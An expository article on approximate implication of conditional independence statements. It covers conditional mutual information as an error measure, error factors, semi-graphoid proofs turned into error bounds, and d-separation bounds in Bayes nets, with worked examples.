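# Approximate implication of conditional independence statements

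## Conditional independence, its error in bits, and the question of approximate implication

In probability and information theory, approximate implication concerns what follows from conditional independence statements that are only nearly true. These statements have the form "X and Y are independent given Z". A set of them implies another if every probability distribution that satisfies the premises exactly also satisfies the conclusion exactly. Real data almost never satisfy the premises exactly, so the question is how far off the conclusion can then be.

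Two random variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third variable Z, written X ⊥ Y | Z, if learning Y does not change the probabilities of X once Z is known. In symbols, p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z) for all x and y and every z of positive probability. For example, taller people in a whole population know more words on average, because very short people are mostly children. Among people of the same age this link nearly disappears, so height and vocabulary are dependent but roughly independent given age. Each letter may also stand for a group of variables, with BC meaning B and C together. X ⊥ Y without a bar means ordinary independence.

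The difficulty arises when conditional independence holds only roughly. Programs that infer the structure of a system from data run statistical tests for conditional independence. Faller and Janzing (2025), in *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models*, point out that these tests are unreliable and that one wrong result can change the inferred graph arbitrarily. They also observe that a dependence too weak for a test to detect affects other tests almost as an exact independence would. Whether it is safe to treat such a weak dependence as an independence depends on the rule of inference.

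### Measuring a departure from independence

The usual yardstick comes from information theory. The entropy of a variable X, in bits, is

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)),

summed over the values of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a constant has none. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) = H(XY) − H(X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. It is zero exactly when X determines Y, a situation called a functional dependency.

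Conditional mutual information combines four entropies:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(XZ) + H(YZ) − H(XYZ) − H(Z).

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) equals H(X|Z) − H(X|YZ), the average drop in uncertainty about X when someone who knows Z also learns Y. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X ⊥ Y | Z, so it can serve as the error of that statement. Conditional entropy is the special case H(Y|X) = I(Y;Y|X), so the error of a functional dependency can be measured the same way.

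Suppose half of a population are children and half are adults. An adult is tall with probability 0.9 and, independently, has a large vocabulary with probability 0.9. For a child, both probabilities are 0.1, again independently. The mutual information between height and vocabulary is then 0 bits given age and 0.32 bits without conditioning on age.

Conditioning can also create dependence. Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, illustrate this with the parity function, where X and Y are independent fair bits and Z is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. Each variable has entropy 1, and each pair has entropy 2, as do all three together. Hence I(Y;Z) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, while I(Y;Z|X) = 2 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 1. Y and Z are independent, but given X, each determines the other. An error bound for one statement therefore does not by itself give a bound for a statement that differs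 only in its condition.

The main tool for connecting them is the chain rule:

I(B;CD|A) = I(B;C|A) + I(B;D|AC).

The identity can be checked by expanding both terms on the right. The first is H(AB) + H(AC) − H(ABC) − H(A), and the second is H(ABC) + H(ACD) − H(ABCD) − H(AC). The terms H(AC) and H(ABC) cancel, leaving the definition of the left side. Because neither term on the right can be negative, each is at most the left side. Most of the positive results on approximate implication rely mainly on repeated use of this identity and non-negativity.

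### Exact and approximate implication

Write Σ for a set of premises and τ for a conclusion. The exact implication Σ ⇒ τ holds if the error of τ is zero whenever every error in Σ is zero. The approximate implication holds if there is a finite number λ such that, for every distribution,

error of τ ≤ λ · (sum of the errors of the premises).

We call λ the error factor and, unless stated otherwise, take it to be the smallest one that works. Kenig and Suciu posed the problem in this form for database constraints, asking when an exact implication "relaxes" to an approximate one. They note that giving each premise its own coefficient changes nothing essential, because the largest coefficient can serve as λ for all of them. Separate coefficients can still give a sharper bound when some premises are much more accurate than others.

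If the bound holds and the premises have zero error, the conclusion must also have zero error, because errors are never negative. An approximate implication therefore always implies the exact one. The open question is whether an exact implication also gives an approximate one.

Kenig (2025), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, gives what is probably the smallest useful example. The premises are A ⊥ B and A ⊥ C | B, and the conclusion is A ⊥ C. The chain rule gives I(A;BC) = I(A;B) + I(A;C|B), and dropping B from the pair BC cannot increase the information about A. So

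I(A;C) ≤ I(A;B) + I(A;C|B).

A factor of 1 is enough, and the numerical cases in the table show how tight this is. In the first three rows, A is a fair bit and B is a noisy reading of A that is right 55% of the time. In the last row, A and B are independent fair bits.

| How C arises | I(A;B) | I(A;C\|B) | Bound | I(A;C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C copies B | 0.0072 | 0 | 0.0072 | 0.0072 |
| C copies B, with 10% mistakes | 0.0072 | 0 | 0.0072 | 0.0046 |
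| C is a second, separate noisy reading of A | 0.0072 | 0.0072 | 0.0144 | 0.0072 |
| C records whether A and B differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row the conclusion's error equals the bound, so no factor below 1 works and the error factor is exactly 1. In the last row the bound holds but is useless. Splitting I(A;BC) in the other order gives I(A;C) + I(A;B|C), so the bound exceeds the conclusion's error by exactly I(A;B|C). An error factor describes the worst case, and for a particular distribution the conclusion's error may be far below the bound.

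Errors in bits also look smaller than they are. A reading that is right 55% of the time instead of 50% has an error of 0.0072 bits, and one that is right 51% of the time has an error of 0.0003 bits. Near independence, the error grows with the square of the departure in probability, so dividing the departure by five divides the error by about twenty-five.

### Why a bound is not automatic

In the example, the same line of algebra gave both the exact implication and the bound, but an exact implication does not by itself give a bound. It constrains only distributions whose premise errors are all zero, so it places no restriction on one whose premise error is a millionth of a bit. Any bound for such a distribution has to come from the shape of the set of possible errors close to the zero-error points.

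Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*, illustrate the possibilities with three plane figures. They warn that the figures are only metaphors, since the simplest real cases involve four variables and have 15 dimensions. In each figure, the height y stands for the premise error, the horizontal coordinate x stands for a quantity that should be at most zero when y = 0, and the grey region contains the pairs (x, y) that can occur. On the line y = 0, all three regions contain exactly the points from x = −1 to x = 0, so they all satisfy the same exact implication that if y = 0, then x ≤ 0.

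The first region is a closed polygon with five sides. One side runs up from the origin along the line x = y, and the polygon lies to its left, so every point in it satisfies x ≤ y. On the bottom line, where y = 0, this inequality gives the exact implication. The factor for this polygon is 1. A shallower side would give a larger factor, but any straight side that rises gives a finite one.

In the second figure, a curve replaces the straight side and leaves the origin horizontally. Suppose the curve is y = x². The region then reaches x = 0.01 at y = 0.0001, a hundred times the premise error, and x = 0.001 at y = 0.000001, a thousand times the premise error. For any λ, the line x = λy cuts through the region near the origin, so no finite factor exists. The conclusion error is still at most the square root of the premise error, so it goes to zero as the premise error does. Each tangent to the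 curve also gives a valid inequality, x ≤ y/(2t) + t/2 for every t > 0. As t shrinks, the constant term vanishes and the coefficient of y grows without limit. The exact implication therefore follows from the infinite family of these inequalities, but not from any single one.

Kenig and Suciu give an algebraic example of the same phenomenon that doesn't involve entropy. It uses triples of numbers with x₁ ≥ 0, x₃ ≥ 0 and x₁x₃ ≥ x₂². If x₁ = 0, then x₂ = 0. But no λ > 0 guarantees x₂ ≤ λx₁, because choosing a positive x₁ below 1/λ, with x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1/x₁, gives x₂ > λx₁. If x₃ is fixed at 1, the condition becomes |x₂| ≤ √x₁, the bound plotted in the second figure.

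Such curves occur among real entropies. In *Structural Properties of Entropic Vectors and Stability of the Ingleton Inequality*, Matveev and Romashchenko (2025) study a four-variable inequality that holds under certain pairs of exact independencies. When those independencies fail by a relative amount ε, the inequality fails by at most order √ε, and the paper shows that no smaller order is possible for one of the pairs.

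The third region is convex, but part of its boundary is missing. Its bottom edge runs from x = −1 to x = 1, and only the half from −1 to 0 belongs to the region. Just above the missing half, the region contains points with x close to 1 and y arbitrarily small. So no factor times y bounds x, and neither does the square root of y or any other function that goes to 0 with y. The error in the conclusion can be near 1 even when the error in the premise is a billionth.

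Suciu (2023), in *Applications of Information Inequalities to Database Theory Problems*, says that in an implication without a factor, the tiniest violation of a premise may cause an arbitrarily large violation of the conclusion. This is true of the third figure, and also of the second if the variables can be arbitrarily large. As Csirmaz (2025) notes in *Exploring the entropic region*, taking n independent copies of a distribution multiplies all its entropies by n, and hence all the errors. With 30,000 copies, a premise error of 0.000001 bits becomes 0.03 bits, and a conclusion error of 0.001 bits becomes 30 bits. If the total entropy stays below a fixed limit, the conclusion's error in the second figure goes to zero along with the premises' errors, whereas in the third it need not.

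### Entropic, almost entropic and polymatroid

A distribution of n variables has one joint entropy for each non-empty group of variables, which gives a list of 2ⁿ − 1 numbers (7 for three variables and 15 for four). There are three collections of such lists, each inside the next, and the figure that applies depends on which collection one uses.

- A list is **entropic** if some actual distribution produces it.
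- A list is **almost entropic** if it is a limit of entropic lists.
- A list is a **polymatroid** if it obeys the Shannon inequalities, the inequalities that follow from the non-negativity of conditional entropy and conditional mutual information, whether or not any distribution produces it.

The parity function shows that the first two differ. Halving all its entropies gives each variable 0.5 bits, and gives each pair and all three together 1 bit. The errors that were zero remain zero, so in any distribution with these entropies the variables would be pairwise independent and any two would determine the third. All three would then have to be uniform over the same number k of values. Each would have entropy log₂ k, which is never 0.5 for a whole number k, so no distribution has these entropies.

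It is still a limit of entropic lists, because every polymatroid on up to three variables is almost entropic. For four or more variables, as *Explicit Entropic Constructions for Coverage, Facility Location, and Graph Cuts* (2026) recounts, some polymatroids are not limits of entropic lists. Nobody has an exact description of the almost entropic lists in these cases.

The entropy function of every distribution is a polymatroid, so a bound proved for all polymatroids holds for every distribution. Polymatroids are also much easier to handle, because finitely many linear inequalities define them. Their region therefore has only flat sides, like the polygon, and Kenig and Suciu prove that every exact implication valid for all polymatroids has a finite factor. This result does not cover implications that hold for all distributions but fail for some polymatroid.

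Conversely, an inequality between entropies that holds for all distributions also holds for their limits, by continuity. An exact implication that holds for all distributions may not, because a list whose premise errors are zero can be the limit of distributions whose premise errors are small but positive, and the implication does not restrict those distributions. This is the missing edge in the third figure. Kaced and Romashchenko found examples of implications that hold for all distributions but fail in the limit.

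### From an exact proof to an error bound

The first step in adapting an exact proof to the approximate case is to check which distributions the exact implication holds for. If it fails for any distribution in the intended class, no factor exists for that class.

The rules used in the proof also matter. If a rule follows from the chain rule and non-negativity, as the semi-graphoid axioms do, the errors in its premises bound the error in its conclusion. A step needs separate treatment if it relies on all probabilities being positive, or on a property of distributions that does not hold for polymatroids in general.

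If a finite factor exists, its size determines whether the bound is useful. When ten premises each have an error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1 limits the conclusion's error to 0.01 bits. A factor of 100 raises that limit to 1 bit, which is no help if the conclusion involves a yes-or-no variable, because the conclusion's error then can't exceed 1 bit anyway. If no finite factor exists, a weaker guarantee may still be possible, such as a square-root bound or a linear bound with a small extra term that grows with the total entropy.

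## Turning a proof from the semi-graphoid axioms into an error bound

Many proofs about conditional independence use only four rules. Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, presented "simple heuristic properties" of this kind as a framework for much of statistical inference. Researchers in automated reasoning then formalized them. According to *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989), Pearl and Verma named the four rules the semi-graphoid axioms. Pearl and Paz used "graphoid" for systems that also obey a fifth rule, the intersection property, which needs an extra condition such as strictly positive probabilities.

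Each of the four axioms has a counterpart for errors, and Kenig lists the two forms together:

| Axiom | Exact rule | Rule for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X ⊥ Y \| Z gives Y ⊥ X \| Z | I(Y;X\|Z) = I(X;Y\|Z) |
| Decomposition | X ⊥ YW \| Z gives X ⊥ Y \| Z | I(X;Y\|Z) ≤ I(X;YW\|Z) |
| Weak union | X ⊥ YW \| Z gives X ⊥ Y \| WZ | I(X;Y\|WZ) ≤ I(X;YW\|Z) |
| Contraction | X ⊥ Y \| Z and X ⊥ W \| YZ give X ⊥ YW \| Z | I(X;YW\|Z) = I(X;Y\|Z) + I(X;W\|YZ) |

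The last three rows all come from the chain rule, which splits the error of X ⊥ YW | Z in either of two orders:

I(X;YW|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|YZ) = I(X;W|Z) + I(X;Y|WZ).

The first split gives contraction directly. Dropping I(X;W|YZ) from it gives decomposition, and dropping I(X;W|Z) from the other split gives weak union. So decomposition and weak union never increase the error, while contraction adds the errors of its two premises.

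Some proofs of the exact axioms give no error bound. Constantinou and Dawid (2015), in *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference*, prove the axioms by replacing one conditional expectation with another that equals it, which fails if the two differ even slightly. The entropy argument needs only non-negativity and the chain rule. *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* (2010) derives the axioms from these two properties for a general class of information measures, and the error rules also hold for any measure in that class.

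### What the rules allow

Decomposition and weak union often occur together, and a lemma by Kenig and Suciu combines them. By this lemma, A ⊥ B | C implies X ⊥ Y | Z with no added error if X is part of A, Y is part of B, and Z contains all of C and nothing from outside A, B and C. One can therefore delete variables from either side of the statement or move them into the condition.

The ban on new variables rules out the step from X ⊥ Y to X ⊥ Y | Z. That step fails in the parity example, where X and Y are independent fair bits and Z records whether they differ.

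The same example shows a common misuse of contraction, which derives X ⊥ YZ from X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z | Y. In the example, X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ Z both hold exactly, but Y and Z together determine X, so X ⊥ YZ has an error of 1 bit. A proof that uses X ⊥ Z in place of X ⊥ Z | Y is wrong even in the exact case, and adding up its errors doesn't give a valid bound.

Some proofs also use statements in which the same variable occurs on both sides of the bar. For these, Constantinou and Dawid include the rule X ⊥ Y | Y, which says that Y gives no further information about X once Y is known. Its error is 0 for every distribution, so it adds nothing to a bound. For instance, they derive XZ ⊥ Y | Z from X ⊥ Y | Z by contracting the premise with Y ⊥ Z | XZ. This second statement always holds, so the conclusion has the same error bound as the premise.

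### Carrying errors through a proof

We can turn a proof into an error bound by assigning an error to each premise and working out a bound for each line in turn. A line that follows by symmetry, decomposition or weak union has the same bound as the line it came from. A line that follows by contraction has the sum of the bounds of the two lines it combines. The last line's bound is the bound on the conclusion's error. It helps to keep the premise errors as symbols until the end, because their coefficients then show how many times each premise was counted.

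Take five people who pass a message down a line, and let A, B, C, D and E be the versions they hear, in order. If each version depended only on the one just before it, the five would form a Markov chain. Constantinou and Dawid use such a chain as an example. Suppose its three defining statements hold only approximately:

- C ⊥ A | B, with error e₁ = 0.002 bits
- D ⊥ AB | C, with error e₂ = 0.003 bits
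- E ⊥ ABC | D, with error e₃ = 0.004 bits

The conclusion is C ⊥ AE | BD, which means that given B and D, the versions on either side of C, the outer versions A and E provide no further information about C. Apart from symmetry, the proof takes five steps.

| Step | Statement | Reason | Error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ⊥ D \| BC | weak union, from D ⊥ AB \| C | e₂ = 0.003 |
| 2 | A ⊥ CD \| B | contraction of C ⊥ A \| B with step 1 | e₁ + e₂ = 0.005 |
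| 3 | A ⊥ C \| BD | weak union, from step 2 | e₁ + e₂ = 0.005 |
| 4 | C ⊥ E \| ABD | weak union, from E ⊥ ABC \| D | e₃ = 0.004 |
| 5 | C ⊥ AE \| BD | contraction of steps 3 and 4 | e₁ + e₂ + e₃ = 0.009 |

Every premise has coefficient 1, so the error factor is at most 1. It can't be smaller, because if B, D and E are constants and A and C are dependent, then e₂ and e₃ are zero, and both e₁ and the conclusion's error equal I(A;C).

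The bound is loose for most distributions, and all the slack comes from the three weak-union steps, because contraction is an equality. Step 1 drops I(B;D|C), step 3 drops I(A;D|B) and step 4 drops I(AB;E|D). The error of the conclusion is exactly 0.009 minus the sum of these three quantities. For example, if the fourth person also overheard the second, and this accounts for the whole error in D ⊥ AB | C, then I(B;D|C) is 0.003. The statement in step 1 then holds exactly, and the bound falls to 0.006.

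### The cost of using a statement twice

A different proof of the same conclusion gives a worse bound. It first proves a natural lemma, A ⊥ CDE | B, by applying contraction twice to A ⊥ C | B with error e₁, A ⊥ D | BC with error at most e₂, and A ⊥ E | BCD with error at most e₃. The last of these follows from E ⊥ ABC | D by weak union. The lemma therefore has error at most e₁ + e₂ + e₃, and weak union then gives A ⊥ C | BDE with the same bound.

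The proof still needs C ⊥ E | BD. This also follows from E ⊥ ABC | D, with error at most e₃. A last contraction gives C ⊥ AE | BD, but now with the bound

e₁ + e₂ + 2e₃ = 0.013.

The extra 0.004 arises because the proof uses E ⊥ ABC | D twice and the bookkeeping charges its full error each time. In this case one charge is enough. The chain rule splits the error of that premise into three parts:

I(E;ABC|D) = I(E;B|D) + I(E;C|BD) + I(E;A|BCD).

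The proof uses I(E;C|BD) in one place and I(E;A|BCD) in the other. These are separate terms of a single expansion, so their sum is at most e₃, and the bound drops back to 0.009. When a proof uses a premise twice, checking whether both uses fit into one expansion like this can tighten the bound.

The decomposition axiom implies both X ⊥ Y and X ⊥ W from X ⊥ YW, and the errors of these two conclusions can add up to twice the error of the premise. This happens when W is a copy of Y, since the errors I(X;Y), I(X;W) and I(X;YW) are then equal.

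Reusing derived statements can make the error bound grow exponentially, because each derived statement carries the coefficients from the steps behind it. A circular proof is the simplest example. From A ⊥ BC with error e, decomposition gives A ⊥ B and weak union gives A ⊥ C | B, each with error at most e. Contraction recombines them into A ⊥ BC, now with the bound 2e. After ten rounds the coefficient is 1,024, so a premise error of 0.001 bits gives a bound of 1.024 bits on the same statement. The coefficient grows just as fast in a long proof that derives each lemma from two consequences of the previous one. One remedy is to keep a joint statement such as A ⊥ BC whole for as long as possible.

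### The bound depends on the proof

The total at the end of a proof is therefore an upper limit on the error factor, and another proof may give a lower one. Published bounds have improved in the same way. For premises that each mention every variable in the system, Kenig and Suciu split a conclusion A ⊥ B | C into one statement for each pair of a variable in A and a variable in B. They bounded the error of each statement by the sum of all the premise errors and added the bounds, which gives a factor of |A| · |B|, where |A| is the number of variables in A. *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (2021) gives the same factor for premises without conditions. Kenig later proved that the smaller of |A| and |B| is enough in both cases. If A and B have five variables each, this lowers the factor from 25 to 5.

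It makes sense to try the bookkeeping first and look for a better proof only if the total is too large to be useful. Finding the smallest factor is a separate computation that doesn't start from any particular proof.

### Which implications this method covers

Any proof that uses only the four axioms gives a finite factor, because it has finitely many steps and each step either copies an earlier bound or adds two of them. The final bound is therefore a sum of premise errors with whole-number coefficients. If the proof contains m contractions, these coefficients add up to at most 2ᵐ, because each contraction can at most double the largest total so far. If the proof uses every premise and every derived statement at most once, no coefficient exceeds 1. The coefficients don't depend on the distribution or on how many values the variables can take.

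The method works only for implications that can be proved from the semi-graphoid axioms. Every implication can be proved this way when the premises are of certain kinds, including the lists of statements that define a Bayes net. Pearl and Paz conjectured that the axioms were enough to prove every implication, but Studený refuted this, as Pearl and colleagues report.

Four variables are enough to see the gap. Take the premises A ⊥ B, C ⊥ D | A, C ⊥ D | B and A ⊥ B | CD, and the conclusion C ⊥ D. Decomposition and weak union can do nothing here, because every premise has a single variable on each side. Contraction can't start either, because no two of the premises fit its pattern. Yet the implication is true, as one can check by writing out the entropies in this identity:

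I(A;B) + I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B) + I(A;B|CD) = I(C;D) + I(A;B|C) + I(A;B|D) + I(C;D|AB).

The left side is the sum of the premise errors. No term on the right side is negative, so I(C;D) is at most that sum and the factor is at most 1. An implication without a semi-graphoid proof can therefore have a good error bound, as long as it follows from Shannon inequalities. If it doesn't, there may be no such bound. For example, when B ⊥ C | D replaces A ⊥ B | CD among the premises, the exact implication still holds, but Kenig and Suciu prove that it has no finite factor.

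## Reading approximate independencies off a Bayes net

For some sets of premises, the error factor never exceeds 1, however long the proof of the conclusion. The most useful such set defines a Bayes net, a model that uses a graph to describe how variables depend on one another. One can read further independencies off the graph without writing out a proof, and the error of each is at most the sum of the premise errors.

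### The graph and its premises

A directed acyclic graph is a set of nodes joined by arrows, in which no route along the arrows leads back to its starting point. In a Bayes net each node is a variable. The parents of a variable are the nodes with an arrow into it, and its descendants are the nodes that one can reach from it along the arrows. The graph stands for a factorization of the joint distribution,

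p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | pa₁) · p(x₂ | pa₂) · … · p(xₙ | paₙ),

where paᵢ denotes the values of the parents of Xᵢ. One could generate such a distribution one variable at a time, looking only at the parents of each new variable.

Three small graphs show how the arrows relate to independence. The chain and the collider in the table come from *On the Logic of Causal Models* (Geiger and Pearl, 2013), and the fork is the earlier example of height and vocabulary.

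| Shape | Example | The two ends | The two ends, given the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet pavement → slipping | dependent | independent |
| Fork | height ← age → vocabulary | dependent | independent |
| Collider | rain → wet pavement ← broken pipe | independent | dependent |

In the chain, rain makes people slip only by wetting the pavement, so once we know whether the pavement is wet, rain makes no further difference to whether they slip. In the collider, rain and broken pipes are unrelated, but if we know the pavement is wet, learning that it rained makes a broken pipe less likely. The same happens if we only know that somebody slipped, since that is evidence of a wet pavement.

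The graphical test called d-separation extends these rules to larger graphs. A trail is a route that may follow arrows in either direction, and a node is a collider on the trail if the arrows on both sides of it point into it. A set of nodes C blocks a trail in either of two situations:

- The trail passes through a member of C that is not a collider on it.
- The trail has a collider that is not in C and has no descendant in C.

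C d-separates A from B if it blocks every trail between them.

Geiger and Pearl use a graph with five nodes and the arrows X₁→X₂, X₁→X₃, X₂→X₄, X₃→X₄ and X₄→X₅. X₁ d-separates X₂ from X₃. Conditioning on X₁ blocks the trail X₂←X₁→X₃, and the collider X₄ blocks the trail X₂→X₄←X₃ because neither X₄ nor its descendant X₅ is in the conditioning set. Adding X₅ to the conditioning set opens the second trail.

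To get the premises, list the variables in an order that puts parents before their children. Each variable then contributes the statement that it is independent of its earlier non-parents given its parents. For the five-node graph these statements are

- X₃ ⊥ X₂ | X₁
- X₄ ⊥ X₁ | X₂X₃
- X₅ ⊥ X₁X₂X₃ | X₄

X₁ and X₂ add no statements to the list because neither has an earlier non-parent. The list is called the recursive basis of the graph, and a distribution factorizes over the graph exactly when it satisfies every statement in it.

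Geiger and Pearl proved that a statement holds in every distribution that satisfies the recursive basis if and only if the semi-graphoid axioms derive it from the basis, and if and only if the corresponding d-separation holds in the graph. For example, X₃ ⊥ X₅ | X₁X₂X₄ follows from the list above because every trail from X₃ to X₅ ends with the arrow X₄→X₅, so X₄ blocks it. *d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013) gives an algorithm that tests for d-separation in time proportional to the number of arrows.

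### The error of the whole diagram

When the premises hold only approximately, the distribution P no longer factorizes over the graph. One can still multiply together P's own conditional probabilities, p(xᵢ | paᵢ), as if it did. The result is a second distribution, P_G, which does factorize. The diagram error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to P_G:

D(P‖P_G) = Σ p(x) · log₂(p(x)/p_G(x)).

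This divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (Friedman, Mosenzon and colleagues, 2013) states that the divergence equals the sum of the errors in the recursive basis. The derivation takes three steps.

1. Any distribution can be written as a product in which each variable depends on all the earlier ones: p(x) = Π p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁).
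2. Dividing this by p_G(x) and taking logarithms gives one term per variable, log₂[p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / p(xᵢ | paᵢ)].
3. The average of that term under P is H(Xᵢ|Paᵢ) − H(Xᵢ|X₁…Xᵢ₋₁), where Paᵢ is the set of parents. If Rᵢ denotes the earlier non-parents, then Paᵢ and Rᵢ together make up X₁…Xᵢ₋₁, so this difference is I(Xᵢ;Rᵢ|Paᵢ).

Adding up the terms gives

D(P‖P_G) = I(X₁;R₁|Pa₁) + I(X₂;R₂|Pa₂) + … + I(Xₙ;Rₙ|Paₙ).

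The order has to respect the graph because the third step needs each variable's parents to be among the earlier variables. In the collider, listing the wet pavement before the rain would make the rule produce "rain is independent of the wet pavement", which is false for most distributions that factorize over that graph.

Different orders that respect the graph can give different premises, but the sum of the premises' errors is the same, because the left side of the identity doesn't depend on the order. For example, if a graph has one arrow A→B and a separate node C, the order A, B, C gives only the premise C ⊥ AB. The order A, C, B gives two premises, C ⊥ A and B ⊥ C | A, whose errors add up to I(C;AB) by the chain rule.

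P_G is also the closest distribution to P among those that factorize over the graph. For any other such distribution Q, D(P‖Q) exceeds D(P‖P_G) by the average divergence between P's conditional probabilities and Q's, summed over the variables. Friedman and colleagues define the distance from P to the graph as the minimum of D(P‖Q) over all distributions Q that factorize over the graph, which therefore equals D(P‖P_G).

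Cowell (2013), in *Conditions Under Which Conditional Independence and Scoring Methods Lead to Identical Selection*, derives the identity while comparing two ways of choosing a graph for a given order of the variables, either by testing independencies or by scoring how well each graph fits the data. Both use the same quantities. For the distribution observed in a data set, the diagram error is the average log-likelihood per observation, in bits, lost by using the best model on the graph instead of the best unrestricted model. Adding arrows into Xᵢ from a set S of earlier variables reduces this error by exactly I(Xᵢ;S|Paᵢ).

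### Why the factor is 1

*Approximate Implication with d-Separation* contains the first proof that the diagram error also limits the error of every independence in the graph, and Kenig later simplified it. If C d-separates A from B, then

I(A;B|C) ≤ I(X₁;R₁|Pa₁) + … + I(Xₙ;Rₙ|Paₙ).

This holds for any number of variables and any number of values per variable. There is no such guarantee in general for undirected graphs, where reading off independencies relies on the intersection property.

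For actual distributions there is a short argument, which compares P with its factorization P_G.

1. P_G factorizes over the graph, so it satisfies A ⊥ B | C exactly.
2. Ignoring all variables other than A, B and C cannot increase the divergence between P and P_G. The full divergence equals the divergence on A, B and C plus the average divergence of the other variables given those three, and the second part is never negative.
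3. On A, B and C, the divergence from P to any distribution that satisfies A ⊥ B | C is at least I(A;B|C).

Together these give I(A;B|C) ≤ D(P‖P_G), and the right side is the sum of the premise errors.

The last step is a standard fact. *Approximate quantum Markov chains* (Sutter, 2018) states it as an equality between I(A;B|C) and the minimum divergence from P to any distribution with A ⊥ B | C. *Robustness of quantum Markov chains* (Ibinson, Linden and Winter, 2006) gives the proof. The fact is also a case of the diagram identity. The fork A ← C → B has A ⊥ B | C as its only premise, so its diagram error is I(A;B|C), which is the minimum divergence from P to any distribution that factorizes over the fork.

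If every distribution that factorizes over one graph also factorizes over another, the second graph's diagram error is at most the first's.

### Kenig's proof by induction

Kenig's proof uses only the chain rule, non-negativity and facts about d-separation, without a factorized distribution, so the bound holds for every polymatroid and not just for distributions. It also avoids counting any premise twice.

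The proof is by induction on the number of variables. The argument depends on where the last variable, Xₙ, occurs in the conclusion. Because Xₙ comes last, it has no children.

**If Xₙ does not occur in A, B or C**, we can delete it from the graph. Removing a node cannot open a trail, so C still d-separates A from B in the smaller graph. The earlier premises alone then bound the error, by the induction hypothesis.

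**Xₙ is on one side.** The conclusion then has the form AXₙ ⊥ B | C. Let Z be the parents of Xₙ outside A and C. No parent of Xₙ can be in B, since its arrow would connect the two sides directly. An open trail from B to a node in Z, given A and C, would continue along the arrow into Xₙ and contradict the conclusion. So B is d-separated from Z given AC, and by contraction the graph also implies AZ ⊥ B | C. This statement doesn't involve Xₙ, so the earlier premises bound its error. The last premise bounds the error of Xₙ ⊥ B | ACZ, because ACZ contains every parent of Xₙ. By contraction, the sum of the two bounds is a bound for AZXₙ ⊥ B | C, and decomposition removes Z without increasing the error.

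**Xₙ is in the condition.** The conclusion then has the form A ⊥ B | CXₙ. Since Xₙ has no children, conditioning on it can only open trails, so C alone d-separates A from B. C must also d-separate Xₙ from A or from B, since otherwise open trails from A and B would meet at Xₙ, and conditioning on Xₙ would connect them. If C d-separates Xₙ from A, then A ⊥ BXₙ | C holds in the graph. The previous case bounds the error of this statement, and weak union moves Xₙ into the condition without increasing the error. The case where C d-separates Xₙ from B is symmetric.

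At each stage the last premise covers one part of the conclusion and the earlier premises cover the rest, so no premise counts more than once.

The theorem in *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* is too strong as stated. *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* represents entropies as areas in a Venn diagram, where I(X;Y|Z) is the part of the overlap between X and Y that lies outside Z. The theorem requires the exact implication to hold only in systems where no area is negative. In those systems X ⊥ Y always implies X ⊥ Y | Z, because if the whole overlap is zero, so is every part of it. For the collider X → Z ← Y, whose only premise is X ⊥ Y, the theorem would therefore give I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y). This inequality fails in the parity example, where the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. Kenig's later version requires the exact implication to hold for all polymatroids, which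 restricts the theorem to d-separated statements and rules out this case.

### The bound is tight

Kenig gives a family of examples in which the conclusion's error equals the sum of the premise errors. The premises are X₁ ⊥ Xᵢ | X₂…Xᵢ₋₁ for each i from 2 to n, and the conclusion is X₁ ⊥ X₂…Xₙ. By the chain rule,

I(X₁;X₂…Xₙ) = I(X₁;X₂) + I(X₁;X₃|X₂) + … + I(X₁;Xₙ|X₂…Xₙ₋₁),

so the two sides agree for every distribution. In the corresponding graph, X₁ has no arrows at all and every other pair of variables is joined. If one lists X₁ last instead of first, the recursive basis shrinks to a single premise, which is the conclusion itself.

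No d-separated statement has a factor below 1 in any graph. Suppose one variable from A and one from B are slightly dependent, and all other variables are constant. No arrow joins these two variables, because an arrow would be a trail that nothing can block. The earlier variable is therefore one of the later variable's earlier non-parents, so the later variable's premise has an error equal to their mutual information. All other premises have zero error, and the conclusion's error is that same mutual information.

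### A chain of four variables

Consider the chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄. Its recursive basis has two premises with the following errors:

- X₃ ⊥ X₁ | X₂, with I(X₃;X₁|X₂) = 0.01 bits
- X₄ ⊥ X₁X₂ | X₃, with I(X₄;X₁X₂|X₃) = 0.02 bits

The diagram error is 0.03 bits. The only trail from X₁ to X₄ passes through X₂, which is not a collider, so X₂ d-separates X₁ from X₄. The theorem then gives I(X₁;X₄|X₂) ≤ 0.03 bits.

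A direct calculation confirms this and shows where the slack is:

I(X₁;X₄|X₂) = 0.03 − I(X₂;X₄|X₃) − I(X₁;X₃|X₂X₄).

Both subtracted terms can be zero. Suppose X₂ is constant, X₃ is a noisy reading of X₁ that carries 0.01 bits of information about it, and X₄ consists of X₃ and a second reading of X₁ that adds 0.02 bits. Then X₄ carries 0.03 bits about X₁, and the bound is exact.

The diagram error also limits how far any probability can be off. Sutter uses Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the summed absolute difference between two distributions by the square root of twice their divergence in nats. For a divergence of 0.03 bits, this sum is at most 0.204. The probability of any event involving the four variables therefore differs between P and P_G by at most half that, about 0.10.

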